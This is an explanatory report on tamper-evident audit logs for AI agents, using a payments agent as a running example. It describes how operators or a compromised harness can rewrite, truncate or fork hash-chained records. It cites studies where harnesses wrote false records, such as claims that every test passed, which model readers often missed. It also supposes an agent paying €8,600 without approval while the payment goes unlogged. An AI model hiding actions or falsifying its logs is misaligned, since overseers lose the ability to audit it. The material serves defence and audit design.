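*Write-once storage* prevents a stored file from being overwritten or deleted for a set period. Providers also call it WORM, for "write once, read many". The level of protection depends on the settings, and AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains how they differ in Amazon's S3 storage service.

| Setting | Who can remove the protection early | When it ends otherwise |
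|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | Users with a special bypass permission | On the date set for the file |
| Compliance mode | No user, including the account's root user | On the date set for the file, which users can postpone but not bring forward |
| Legal hold | Any user with permission to place or remove holds | Only when someone removes it |

In compliance mode, even the *root user*, the account owner's login, which can normally do anything in the account, cannot delete the file before its retention date. The only way to do so is to delete the AWS account. If the firm's other systems ran in that account, they would be lost too. But if the firm has followed the usual advice and kept its logs in a separate account, deleting that account would remove little besides the logs.

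Governance mode gives much weaker protection than a compliance report may suggest. To delete a protected file, a user needs the bypass permission and must include an explicit instruction to bypass the lock. The AWS web console adds that instruction by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete the file there as if it were not locked.

Even compliance mode protects only a specific version of a file. Suppose the firm stores the record for 4 March as one file, and an administrator uploads an altered file under the same name. The storage service keeps both versions, but anyone who opens the file by name gets the altered one. An ordinary delete command also returns a success message, but it only adds a marker that makes the file appear deleted, and the locked version remains stored. An auditor who wants the original has to request the full list of versions and their dates.

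The length of the lock can also be a weak point. The storage area's default lock period applies only if the uploader doesn't set a different one for the file, so a program with the right permission could upload the March record with a one-day lock. The firm can prevent this by setting a minimum period in the storage area's policy.

These rules cover only what the customer's users can do. The firm and its auditor have to rely on the provider's word or on outside assessments of the provider to judge whether its staff could alter a file.

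### Is write-once storage enough?

A properly configured write-once storage lock rules out most later edits and deletions by anyone at the firm. AWS says that Cohasset Associates, an outside assessor, has evaluated its locks for use under several sets of US financial regulations. People who sell or buy write-once storage sometimes go further and treat it as the answer to the whole problem, arguing that an auditor can believe a record that not even the account owner can change.

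But the operator still controls everything that happens before the lock. Someone with access to the harness could change €12,400 to €21,400 while the entry was waiting for upload, and the storage would then protect the wrong figure for years. The operator also decides which events the harness records and whether recording is on. Locking the agent's record for 4 March would have preserved a file that lacked the €8,600 payment.

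Stronger systems can have the same limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder that hashes its entries and stores reference values on a blockchain, but it lists completeness as a "non-goal" because the recorder cannot guarantee that every event reaches it. Brömme warns that a compromised harness or logging system could suppress the real events and submit harmless ones in their place.

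The audit trail is worth keeping in write-once storage, preferably in compliance mode. The auditor also needs a record from another party to check whether the entries were correct and complete.

### Who could change the €12,400

If the harness correctly records €12,400 for G-204 and somebody later wants to change the entry to €21,400, the logging arrangement determines who could do so.

| Arrangement | Who could change the amount in the stored entry | What an auditor might find |
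|---|---|---|
| File on the harness's server, with the agent's command line under the harness's account | Agent, harness, anyone on the automation team with access, server administrator, cloud account owner | Possibly nothing |
| The same file, with the agent's commands under a separate account | All of the above except the agent | Possibly nothing |
| Database run by IT security, with an append-only interface for the harness | Database administrator, cloud account owner | The command, if the database logs it somewhere the administrator cannot edit |
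| Local file plus a copy sent at once to IT security's account | Automation team for the local entry; IT security's administrator and account owner for the copy | Two entries that differ, unless both sides change theirs |
| Write-once storage in governance mode | Anyone with the bypass permission, by deleting the locked version and uploading another | A version with a later upload date |
| Write-once storage in compliance mode | No user at the firm until the lock expires, though someone could add a newer version | Both versions |
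| Any of these, with a hash lodged outside the firm | The same people as before | A mismatch with the lodged hash |

If the firm rents the storage, the provider also belongs on the list. None of the arrangements would stop the harness from writing €21,400 in the first place. However, the treasury team would still have a record of the €12,400 payment under G-204 in the gateway's log, which the automation team cannot access.

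## How a record is made tamper-evident

An outsider who receives the agent's record may not have access to the gateway's log, so they need another way to tell whether someone has altered the €12,400 figure. The usual method starts with a hash chain, which takes only a few lines of code. A chain alone misses several kinds of tampering, and most remedies depend on someone outside the firm.

### Linking the four payments

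Audit records often use SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. It is quick to compute, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same hash. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Haber and Stornetta used such functions to link a series of timestamps, and designers of audit logs later adopted the idea.

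In a hash chain, each hash covers one entry and the hash before it:

```
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)
```

Here H is the hash function, r_i is entry number i, h_{i-1} is the hash of the entry before it, and || means that the program joins the two end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the record for 4 March looks like this:

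| i | Entry | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G-201, packaging firm, €4,150 | 0000 | 7c1f |
| 2 | G-202, haulier, €1,980 | 7c1f | a93e |
| 3 | G-203, cleaning contractor, €760 | a93e | 04d2 |
| 4 | G-204, machine-parts maker, €12,400 | 04d2 | e6b8 |

Suppose somebody changes the haulier's amount to €9,180. A verifier hashes the altered entry together with 7c1f and gets, say, 51bc. The file has a93e, so the check fails at entry 2. If the person also replaces a93e with 51bc in that row, entry 2 passes but the check fails at entry 3, which still lists a93e as its previous hash. Each correction moves the failure one row down. Removing the haulier's entry or swapping it with another also breaks a link, even if the firm had a good reason, such as a request to erase personal data.

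Entry 4 is easier to alter undetected because no entry follows it. Someone who changes the €12,400 and replaces e6b8 with the new hash leaves no broken link.

### Writing an entry the same way every time

A hash function works on bytes, so a program has to *serialize* each entry first, which means writing its fields out in a definite order and format. These two lines describe the same payment:

```
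{"payee":"Haulier","amount":1980.00}
{"amount":1980,"payee":"Haulier"}
```

If the harness used the first form and the auditor's program used the second, the auditor would get a tampering alarm for a record that nobody had changed.

The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published as RFC 8785, prevents this by sorting the field names, setting one format for numbers and removing unnecessary spaces. It would turn both lines above into the second one. Sharif's draft uses this scheme, while *Agent Flight Recorder* uses the deterministic form of CBOR, a compact binary format. Neither helps if the harness stores the amount as text, because the text "1980.00" is different data from the number 1980. Brömme adds that a format needs rules for timestamps, redaction and attachments.

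Changing the hashing rules later can also make intact entries fail verification. The documentation of *waxseal*, a logging library for agents, describes a production system that began to include more fields in its hashes without marking which entries followed the new rule. Every older entry then failed verification. The library's author doesn't name the system, and this is only the author's account, but the mistake is easy to make. Each entry should identify the version of the format that produced its hash.

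### Changes that leave a valid chain

An administrator who can edit the file can usually also run the program that builds the chain. After changing the haulier's amount, the administrator can recalculate the hashes of entries 2, 3 and 4, making every link valid again. In the tests for *Agent Flight Recorder*, recording and chaining an entry took about 48 microseconds. At that rate, rebuilding a chain of 10,000 entries would take about half a second.

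In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) describe a system that screens plans for editing genomes and keeps a hash-chained audit log. They write that the chain detects accidental corruption and tampering by people without special privileges, but not a rewrite by someone who controls both the log and the program that verifies it. Developers don't always mention this weakness.

Shortening the record is even easier. If the administrator deletes entry 4, the remaining three still form a valid chain, because the first part of a valid chain is always valid on its own. A reader who receives only those three entries cannot tell that the record ever included the €12,400.

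The firm could also keep two versions of the log, one with €1,980 for the haulier and one with €9,180, and show them to different people. Both versions would pass every check, and the haulier and the auditor would discover the difference only by comparing their final hashes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, treat this as a central problem because the organisation that runs a log is its only author and can produce snapshots with conflicting histories.

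### Keys and signatures

A *keyed hash* makes a rewrite harder. The program mixes a secret key into each hash, so someone who edits the file without the key can't calculate the new hashes. HMAC is the standard method.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a chain of this kind. The log holds signed human decisions about whether a halted agent may resume. Each entry's keyed hash covers its number, its content and the previous keyed hash. Fernandez created logs of ten entries and tampered with them in five ways:

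- changing a field in a middle entry
- deleting a middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
- replacing a keyed hash with random characters
- forging the first entry's keyed hash and updating the second entry to match

The verifier detected the tampering in all 500 trials, 100 for each method. This is good evidence that the code works as designed, but it doesn't measure how often real tampering would succeed, because the simulated attacker never had the key. Fernandez also didn't test removing entries from the end of the log, which the verifier can't detect in a keyed chain unless it knows how many entries to expect.

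Anyone with the key can forge entries, because the same key creates and checks the keyed hashes. The harness uses the key to write every entry, so an intruder who takes over the harness can use it too. An auditor who wants to check the hashes also needs the key, and could then forge entries just as the firm could. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter note that logging schemes with shared secret keys therefore don't let the public verify the logs.

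In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, found a way to limit the damage from a stolen key. The logging machine hashes its key after each entry and destroys the old one:

```
A_{j+1} = H(A_j)
```

Because reversing the hash is infeasible, an intruder who breaks into the harness's server at 15:00 would get the key for the next entry but not the keys that protected the four payments. The intruder can still delete entries but cannot write valid replacements. A second, trusted machine holds the first key, so it can derive the others and check the log. When the log closes normally, the server adds a final entry and destroys the last key, so the trusted machine can also detect if somebody has cut the log short.

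Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no cryptography can protect entries written after a break-in, because the intruder then controls what the logging machine writes. The trusted machine also has to receive the log at some point, or nobody will detect any tampering. If the firm's IT security team held the first key, the firm could use this scheme against an outside intruder. The scheme would do little for a supplier in a dispute with the firm, because the firm could use that key to rebuild the whole chain.

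A *digital signature* solves the auditor's problem. The firm signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create new signatures. Yavuz and colleagues point out that this takes more computing time for both the writer and the verifier. The firm can still change the record and sign it again. But if it has signed two different final hashes for the same four-entry record, anyone who obtains both has evidence that it made two versions, or that somebody else used its key.

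A valid signature also doesn't show that a decision is new. Fernandez submitted the same signed decision 1,000 times within five minutes, and a verifier that checked only the decision's signature and age accepted every copy. Once the verifier also kept a list of identifiers it had already received, it accepted the first copy and rejected the other 999. A payments system needs the same check, or an agent could use one signed approval for two payments.

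### Proving one payment without showing the rest

Suppose the cleaning contractor asks for proof that the record includes its €760. With a hash chain, the firm would have to show every entry from that payment to the end, including how much it paid the machine-parts maker. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs:

```
a = H(r_1)    b = H(r_2)    c = H(r_3)    d = H(r_4)

left  = H(a || b)
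right = H(c || d)
root  = H(left || right)
```

The firm gives the contractor entry 3 and the values `d` and `left`. The contractor hashes the entry to get `c`, combines it with `d` to get `right`, and combines `left` with `right` to get the root. If the result matches a root the contractor got from a reliable source, the entry was part of the record when the firm calculated that root.

Doubling the number of entries adds one value to the proof, so a proof for a record with a million entries needs about 20 values. Crosby and Wallach's prototype could prove with 3 KB of data that an event belonged to a log of 80 million events, while a classic hash chain might have needed 800 MB. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, far more than an agent that pays suppliers would produce.

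Their design also lets an auditor check that a later version of the record extends an earlier one. After the first two payments, the root is `left`. Suppose the auditor writes it down at 10:30, and in the evening the firm supplies the new root and `right`. The auditor hashes `left` and `right` together. If the result matches the new root, the auditor knows the first two entries are unchanged without having read any entries.

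The firm can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain, so neither reveals tampering unless somebody holds an earlier root and checks the log against it. Crosby and Wallach insist that a log isn't tamper-evident if nobody examines it. Their scheme assumes at least one honest auditor and requires those who send events to the log to forward the signed roots they receive to auditors immediately. Otherwise, the firm could show different versions of the log to different readers.

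### Timestamps from outside

Haber and Stornetta wanted to let an inventor prove when a document existed without showing it to anyone. In their basic scheme, the inventor sends only the document's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The service doesn't need to keep a copy of anything.

A dishonest service could still sign a false date. To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta had the service include data from the previous request in each new certificate. The service then cannot insert a backdated certificate between two it has already issued, because the later one already contains the hash of the earlier one's document. Someone who doubts a certificate can ask the next customer for theirs, then the customer after that. The service could cheat only by creating a fake series of certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger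 would check.

Their alternative needs no central service. The document's hash selects *k* users at random, and each signs the hash together with the time. If a fraction ε of all users would cooperate in a fraud, a forger must try about ε⁻ᵏ hashes before finding one that selects only accomplices. If half the users would cooperate and 40 signatures are required, that takes about a trillion attempts.

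The company Surety has used the ideas from the paper since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber holding a copy of the *New York Times* with Surety's then-current hash printed in it. Surety would have to replace every copy of the newspaper to change the history behind that hash unnoticed.

A firm can buy timestamps from a *timestamp authority*, and EU law gives some of these timestamps particular weight in court. If the firm has its final hash, e6b8, stamped at 18:00 on 4 March, an administrator who rewrites the chain in April will get a different final hash with no March timestamp. The reader must trust the authority's clock and its control of its signing key. The timestamp shows that the record existed by 18:00, but not when the payments took place.

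A timestamp protects less well against a shortened record or a second version. The authority will stamp any hash it receives, so the firm could have two versions stamped on the same evening. It could also have the record stamped at noon, when it had three entries, and again at 18:00, when it had four. If the firm later deletes the fourth entry and shows only the noon timestamp, the reader won't know that the 18:00 timestamp exists.

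### Checkpoints and witnesses

The firm can close that gap by giving a *checkpoint*, which consists of the latest hash and the number of entries, to a *witness*, a party it does not control. The witness keeps the checkpoint and gives it to readers. For 4 March, the evening checkpoint would be "4 entries, e6b8". A reader could then detect a file with only three entries from the count, and a rewritten file with four entries from the hash.

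Brian Kuan's *halo-record*, an open-source Python package for recording an agent's actions, chains the entries with SHA-256, and anyone can verify the chain without a key. If the operator switches on the witness function, the witness receives only the count and the latest hash, with no information about the payments themselves. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customers. Kuan plans to fund the project by running a witness service. He told Help Net Security that the early users were mostly engineers and security researchers trying the package out.

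An outside witness cannot prove "completeness" in the sense used here, despite the claim in the package's documentation, because the count leaves out any payment that the harness never recorded.

More frequent checkpoints leave less time to alter the record undetected. If the firm lodges checkpoints at noon and 18:00, somebody could delete the 14:20 payment at 15:00, and the 18:00 checkpoint would cover a record with three entries. The firm could lodge a checkpoint after every payment, which would be practical at four or five payments a day.

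A witness can also expose two versions if the haulier and the auditor both ask it for the checkpoint. To do this reliably, it has to check that each new checkpoint extends the last one. A draft on agent records submitted to the IETF has witnesses make this check, add their own signatures and publish those signatures where the keeper of the log cannot change them. The reader still has to trust the witness not to collude with the firm or lose its files, so a firm with a lot at stake might use several witnesses.

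A *transparency log* makes checkpoints public in an append-only Merkle tree that anyone can inspect. The best-known examples list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A log's operator could in principle show different trees to different people, so readers depend on others to monitor the log and compare what they see.

A *public blockchain* is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so no single company can rewrite it. The firm can pay a small fee to store a checkpoint there, where anyone can read it.

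### What the *Agent Flight Recorder* tests found

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built *Agent Flight Recorder* in layers to measure what each layer added. They began with a plain log, then gave the entries a fixed structure, linked them in a hash chain, grouped them into Merkle trees of 100 entries and sent each tree's root to a blockchain.

The detection test used a log of 10,000 synthetic events, with each attack carried out at eight positions spread through the log and at each of the last two events. No configuration raised a false alarm.

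| Attack | Plain or structured log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a conflicting version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain's detection rate was 90% because it caught edits at nine of the ten chosen positions. It missed only the edit to the final event, for the same reason that entry 4 is exposed in the firm's record. If edits were made at random positions among the 10,000 events, it would miss far fewer than one in ten. Adding Merkle trees closed this gap because the recorder had already stored the final event's hash when it completed the last group, and the altered event no longer matched that hash.

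The last row is more important for a dispute with the firm. An insider who changes a payment and recalculates everything after it creates a conflicting version of the record. Neither the chain nor the Merkle trees detected such a version at any position. The researchers detected it only by comparing its roots with those on the blockchain. A witness or a transparency log should in principle allow the same comparison, but the researchers built neither, so the study doesn't show that a blockchain performs better.

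The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes, against 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for the plain log. It therefore added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the paper's summary presents the totals as the overhead. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder had to sign a blockchain transaction at the end of each group, but this is still much shorter than the gateway's response time of nearly two seconds. In a replay of 38 events from real coding agents, the full system added only about 14 microseconds per event.

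The fee estimates come from 100 transactions on a test network. With one root for every 100 events, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Both figures depend on assumed prices. A payments agent that makes four or five payments a day needs a different schedule, because a group of 100 would take about a month to fill, and the record would have no outside anchor in the meantime. At the same prices, one checkpoint each working day would cost about $1,700 a year on the main network and less than a dollar on the cheaper one.

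The study also tested how easily an investigator could find relevant events in the log. Text searches of the plain log returned 79 events for safety checks and 13 for delegated actions, with only one relevant event in each set. Searches by field returned only the relevant event in both cases. This improvement came from giving the entries a fixed structure, before the researchers added any hashing. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and they compared the system with a plain log rather than an established audit product.

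The system has other weaknesses that the detection rates don't reflect. Events that the recorder writes after an intruder takes over may be false. If the operator loses the events, the roots on the blockchain show only that a log existed. The operator can also delay sending a root, and nobody will notice unless an outsider is watching for it.

### When a blockchain is worth using

A reader of the March record relies on a different party for each kind of anchor, and some anchors are better than others at revealing that the record was shortened or that a second version exists.

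| Anchor | What the reader relies on | Reveals a shortened record? | Reveals two versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | Its clock and signing key | Only if the firm produces the latest timestamp | Not by itself |
| Witness | Its honesty and its copy of the checkpoints | Yes, if a checkpoint covered the missing entries | Yes, if both readers ask the same witness |
| Transparency log | Its operator and the people who monitor it | Yes, if the reader can identify the firm's checkpoints | Yes, on the same condition |
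| Public blockchain | The network staying available and its past entries staying fixed | Yes, if the reader can identify the firm's checkpoints | Yes, on the same condition |

*Agent Flight Recorder* argues that a blockchain is justified when two organisations have a dispute and did not agree on a neutral intermediary beforehand. The firm and the machine-parts maker could be in this position in November if neither had thought about witnesses in March. The paper says that using a timestamp authority, a witness or a transparency log requires both sides to have agreed in advance to trust it.

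That overstates the difference. The parts maker could decide in November to trust a well-known timestamp authority, even if it had never heard of that authority in March. A blockchain also requires some preparation, because the reader has to know which account on it belongs to the firm. If the firm never announced its account, it could store two versions from two accounts and later reveal whichever version suited it. *Agent Flight Recorder* deals with this by having each recorder publish its account separately, for example in a signed statement. The parts maker would need that statement to date from before the dispute.

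A blockchain adds little if the firm's own auditor is the only reader. According to the paper itself, a hash chain in write-once storage is sufficient for internal audits, and a timestamp authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already chosen an auditor. Brömme, who also proposes blockchain anchoring, says the same approach could work with other anchors. A blockchain also does not reliably show the order of events, because fees and network delays can affect which checkpoint it stores first.

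For the supplier payments, the firm could sensibly chain the entries, send a checkpoint to its external auditor after each payment, and have the final hash timestamped every evening. The auditor's copies would reveal a shortened record or a second version, and a supplier who distrusts the auditor could use the timestamp to check the date. A blockchain would make more sense for agents that trade with many unfamiliar companies, provided each company publishes its account before trading.

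## How missing actions are found

The agent's record for 4 March has four entries and an intact hash chain, but it does not include the €8,600 payment to the office-equipment dealer. Somebody may have hidden the payment, but software also loses entries in ordinary use, and the file can look the same in both cases.

### Ordinary causes of a gap

Some operators drop entries on purpose to save storage. They *sample* their monitoring data, keeping only a fraction of it. If the firm kept one tool call in ten, chosen at random, the chance of finding all five payments in the log would be one in 100,000. An auditor can't count payments from such a sample, though an engineer can still use it to estimate the average response time.

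Changing the *log level* can keep a whole class of entries out of an application log. Programmers usually mark each line with a level, such as INFO for routine events or ERROR for failures, and the operator sets the lowest level that the program records. The application-log line for G-204 is marked INFO. If someone raised the threshold to ERROR because the disk was filling up, the log would stop recording successful payments but still record failed ones.

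Crashes can also cause missing entries. A harness that writes its entry after the gateway replies will lose the entry if it crashes between the reply and the write. Many programs also hold entries in memory and write them in batches, so one crash can erase several. In 365 records from coding agents, Dai and colleagues found 14 cases in which the last item was missing because the run had crashed or reached its time limit. If the harness also writes an entry before each payment, a crash leaves an entry with no result, so the auditor knows which payment to check.

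Missing actions are hardest to notice when the agent acts through a path that isn't recorded. Suppose the agent has a command line as well as the payment tool, and starts a script that pays the dealer. The harness may record only that the agent started a script. Actions can also go unrecorded when a programmer adds a tool in a hurry, or when a second agent's harness keeps no record.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an organisation's documents and emails, had a gap of this kind in 2025. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, the security researcher Zack Korman reports noticing on 4 July that Copilot sometimes opened a file and returned its contents without this appearing in the audit log. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft reportedly rated the flaw "important", fixed it on 17 August and chose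 not to notify customers.

Accounts differ on how much was missing. The database describes file access without any log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that there was an audit event, but that it lacked the name of the file Copilot had used in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. The article's author ran a test after the fix and found the file details in the audit record, which is encouraging but is only one test. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists no direct harm, but this is weak reassurance because a customer searching older logs could hardly tell an event missing its file name from one for a question that needed no file.

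### Sequence numbers and "still running" entries

The simplest defence is to number the entries. If somebody deletes entry 3, the jump from 2 to 4 reveals it. A hash chain would also break there, but the numbers show how many entries are missing. They also reveal accidental losses, such as an entry that never reached the IT security team's copy.

Whether a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering depends on when the harness assigns the numbers. If it assigns number 5 before sending the payment to the dealer and crashes before writing the entry, the next entry will be number 6 and the gap will be visible. If it assigns a number only when it writes an entry, the next entry will be number 5 and there will be no gap. An action that never reaches the recording code also leaves no gap, because it never gets a number. Numbering would not have exposed the Copilot gap either, because an event recorded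 without a file name still gets a number.

Missing numbers can also be false alarms, because many databases use up a number when a write fails. The operator needs another record of failed writes before treating a gap as a lost entry.

Numbers that another party assigns are more useful. The gateway gave the day's payments the references G-201 to G-205, and the harness copied the first four into its record. If the agent's first payment on 5 March has the reference G-206, somebody with only the agent's file can see that G-205 is missing. The gap is a good reason to ask the treasury team for its log, but it doesn't prove that the agent made the payment, since the firm's staff may also pay suppliers through the gateway.

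Numbering entries doesn't show whether recording was on during a quiet period, because there may have been no actions to number. The harness can also write a "still running" entry, often called a *heartbeat*, every minute. If recording was off from 16:30 to 17:00, about thirty heartbeats will be missing, so a reader can tell that half hour from one in which the agent was idle.

An unbroken series of heartbeats shows only that the code that writes them was working. The code that records payments may have failed separately, or a payment may have bypassed it. A harness that falsifies its log can also add missing heartbeats later. The firm can prevent this by sending each heartbeat to another team's system that records its arrival time. However, the harness could still send heartbeats on time while leaving a payment out of the log.

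### Why an intact file cannot prove that it is complete

Zhao gives a short proof that no better numbering or hashing will solve this problem. It compares two possible histories, or *worlds*, that leave the same records. For the supplier payments, it goes like this:

1. In one world, the agent makes four payments on 4 March. The accounts manager has approved them all, and the harness records all four.
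2. In the other world, the agent makes the same four payments and also pays the dealer €8,600 without approval. The harness leaves the fifth payment out.
3. The two files are identical. They have the same entries, the same hashes and the same signature, and the witness holds the same checkpoint, "4 entries, e6b8".
4. A reader who has only this material must therefore reach the same conclusion in both worlds.
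5. "The manager approved every payment the agent made" is false in the world with five payments. "The agent made a payment without approval" is false in the world with four. A reader who wants to be sure of never being wrong can only answer that the file doesn't settle the question.

The proof works whenever the harness could leave out an unapproved action without changing any independent record that the reader consults. Longer signing keys and more frequent checkpoints don't change this, because they protect only the entries that the harness submits. But the gateway's log has four payments in one world and five in the other, so a reader who consults it can tell the two worlds apart.

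Zhao explicitly assumes that the agent and its team write their own records and may leave actions out, but never record an action the agent did not take. Zhao also assumes that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, that the agent and its team cannot alter or forge those records, and that any approval these writers record under a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

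Some of these assumptions are generous, since harnesses can invent entries and gateways can have faults. Dropping them would still not make an intact file proof that nothing is missing, because it would only add more scenarios that fit the same records. The proof does depend on the assumption that the harness can omit entries. If a reader had good independent evidence that it could not, the scenario with the hidden payment would be ruled out and the proof would no longer apply.

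The argument is about what the records can prove, not how often they are incomplete. A firm with a simple, well-tested harness may have complete records all year. Zhao's email case is a teaching example, so evidence about real harnesses has to come from elsewhere.

### False records with valid chains

*Hearsay*, a study by Dai and colleagues, supplies much of that evidence, mostly from coding agents. The study used a language model to read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and quote the file and line behind each verdict. None of the sixteen, including the three with append-only logs, kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

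A model from another company read the same code, reached the same verdict in fifteen of the sixteen cases and also found no record that an outsider could check. People rechecked a sample of the audit's other findings but not this one, so the result depends on two models' reading of the code. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding assistant, and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In the other 14 it inserted a passage the model had never produced, reporting that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as the two-worlds argument predicts, because the program hashed whatever the harness wrote.

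SWE-agent, another coding harness, left gaps in its records without any interference. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or uses an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the harness rejects the reply and requests a new one, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the records omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 of 28 runs had gaps.

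Of the missing calls, 35 were requests that SWE-agent had refused, so they were attempts rather than completed actions. The researchers could not explain the other two. A payments auditor would still want to see refused attempts, for example if an agent had tried three times to pay an invoice to a new bank account. Of 365 unaltered records, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, and nearly all of them came from the SWE-agent harness.

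### Readers rarely notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced reader could sense that something was missing from a record. They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks and made one change to each of 115 records, removing, rewriting or adding an item. Three language models read the altered and original copies in separate sessions. Twenty people also read them, with three judging each copy.

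| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered | Removed items noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 35% |

Gemini's 85% detection rate comes with many false alarms. If ten records in a thousand were altered, Gemini would catch eight or nine of them and wrongly flag more than 400 others. Claude would catch only five and wrongly flag about 50. Neither would be much use to an auditor who has to follow up every warning.

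The alterations were fairly careful. The researchers revised their method until Claude, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. DeepSeek picked correctly 61% of the time on the same pairs, so the alterations probably left some traces. Less careful tampering would be easier to notice.

Missing replies were especially hard to detect. The researchers asked two of the models whether the aider records were faithful accounts. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek suspected 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 faithful ones. Claude did much better with the invented passage, which it identified in all 14 records because the passage mentioned a test run whose output was not in the record. DeepSeek suspected 11 of those 14,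 the same number as among the faithful records.

When given the unaltered records, the model readers correctly named the software fault behind a task in 74% to 91% of runs. But they were overconfident about their evidence. Gemini's output classed 96% of the passages it cited as resting on something other than the agent's own words, when only 41% did. A fluent and correct explanation of what went wrong therefore doesn't show that the record is complete.

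### A second writer

Dai and colleagues' remedy was a *second writer*, a component outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. They placed it at two points that a harness has to use. A program between the harness and the model logs every request and reply, and the test environment logs every program that starts and every file that changes. The researchers chain these entries into a ledger and have a public service timestamp it.

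Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record. An item found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and an item found only in the record was invented or rewritten. Each record format needs a rule for splitting the file into comparable items and a few exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself.

| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
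|---|---|---|
| aider writing false records as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Held-out records, with some exemptions added afterwards | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 under the original exemptions, 1 of 115 with the later ones |
| Runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses, with every rule fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, with the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm rate on the held-out records is open to dispute. Using only the three kinds of exemption they had named before reading these records, the researchers wrongly flagged 37 of them, nearly a third. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness had recorded the run's last tool result but never sent it to the model, so the result wasn't in the log of model traffic. Once the researchers exempted such results in every format and made a few smaller changes, only one false alarm remained. That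 figure makes the method look better than it is, because they wrote some of the exemptions after seeing the results on these records.

The GPT-5.5 runs are a fairer test because the researchers fixed the rules and exemptions before any of the records existed. There were no false alarms in 84 unaltered records. The comparison reported missing items in 15 of them, but these were calls that SWE-agent had really dropped. The rules could also detect mismatches, since all 199 unaltered records raised an alarm when the researchers compared them with the ledger from a different task.

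The 52 of 56 in the last row includes five omissions that the scoring script, which the researchers had finalized in advance, missed at first. These were among eight omissions in a harness that stores its record in a database, and the script found them only after the researchers decoded the database export. Operators who adopt this method should expect similar work for each new record format, and probably some false alarms at the start.

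The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false items that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed. All 35 that repeated a genuine item succeeded, because the rules checked only whether the item appeared in the ledger, not how many times. A one-line fix stopped this but caused false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness. The same mistake is easy to make with payments. If a firm paid a supplier €760 once but its record shows two such payments, a careless comparison could match both to the same line in the gateway's log.

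An operator who runs the ledger can also falsify it, but the model provider's stored copies can be used to check it. For the 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, the comparison gave the same results whether it used the provider's copies or the ledger. For the two harnesses that the researchers tested later, the provider returned only 426 of 584 copies. All 426 matched, but an auditor could not count on getting a full set.

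Comparing logs still misses some things. If the harness never sends the last tool result to the model, the log of model traffic does not contain it, which is why the comparison missed one rewrite in the GPT-5.5 runs. No second log writer covered the prompts that the harness wrote. A harness can also pass false information to both the model and the record. In one experiment, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before either received it, so the log of model traffic contained the false result too. The log of programs revealed the change in all 11 runs where it took effect, because that log included the test program's failure code.

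Checking payments also requires both the model provider's copy, which shows what the agent proposed, and the gateway's log, which shows what the harness did. The study covers only five coding harnesses, tasks of at most seven minutes and a single operator, so its detection rates don't transfer to a payments agent. Its method should transfer more easily, because payments have reference numbers and exact amounts, which are simpler to match than free text.

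### Reconciling the fifth payment

Accountants have long compared separately kept records this way and call it *reconciliation*. The firm's auditor would get the agent's record from the automation team and the gateway's log from treasury, both covering all of 4 March in the same time zone. Each gateway reference should appear once in each file, with the same payee and amount.

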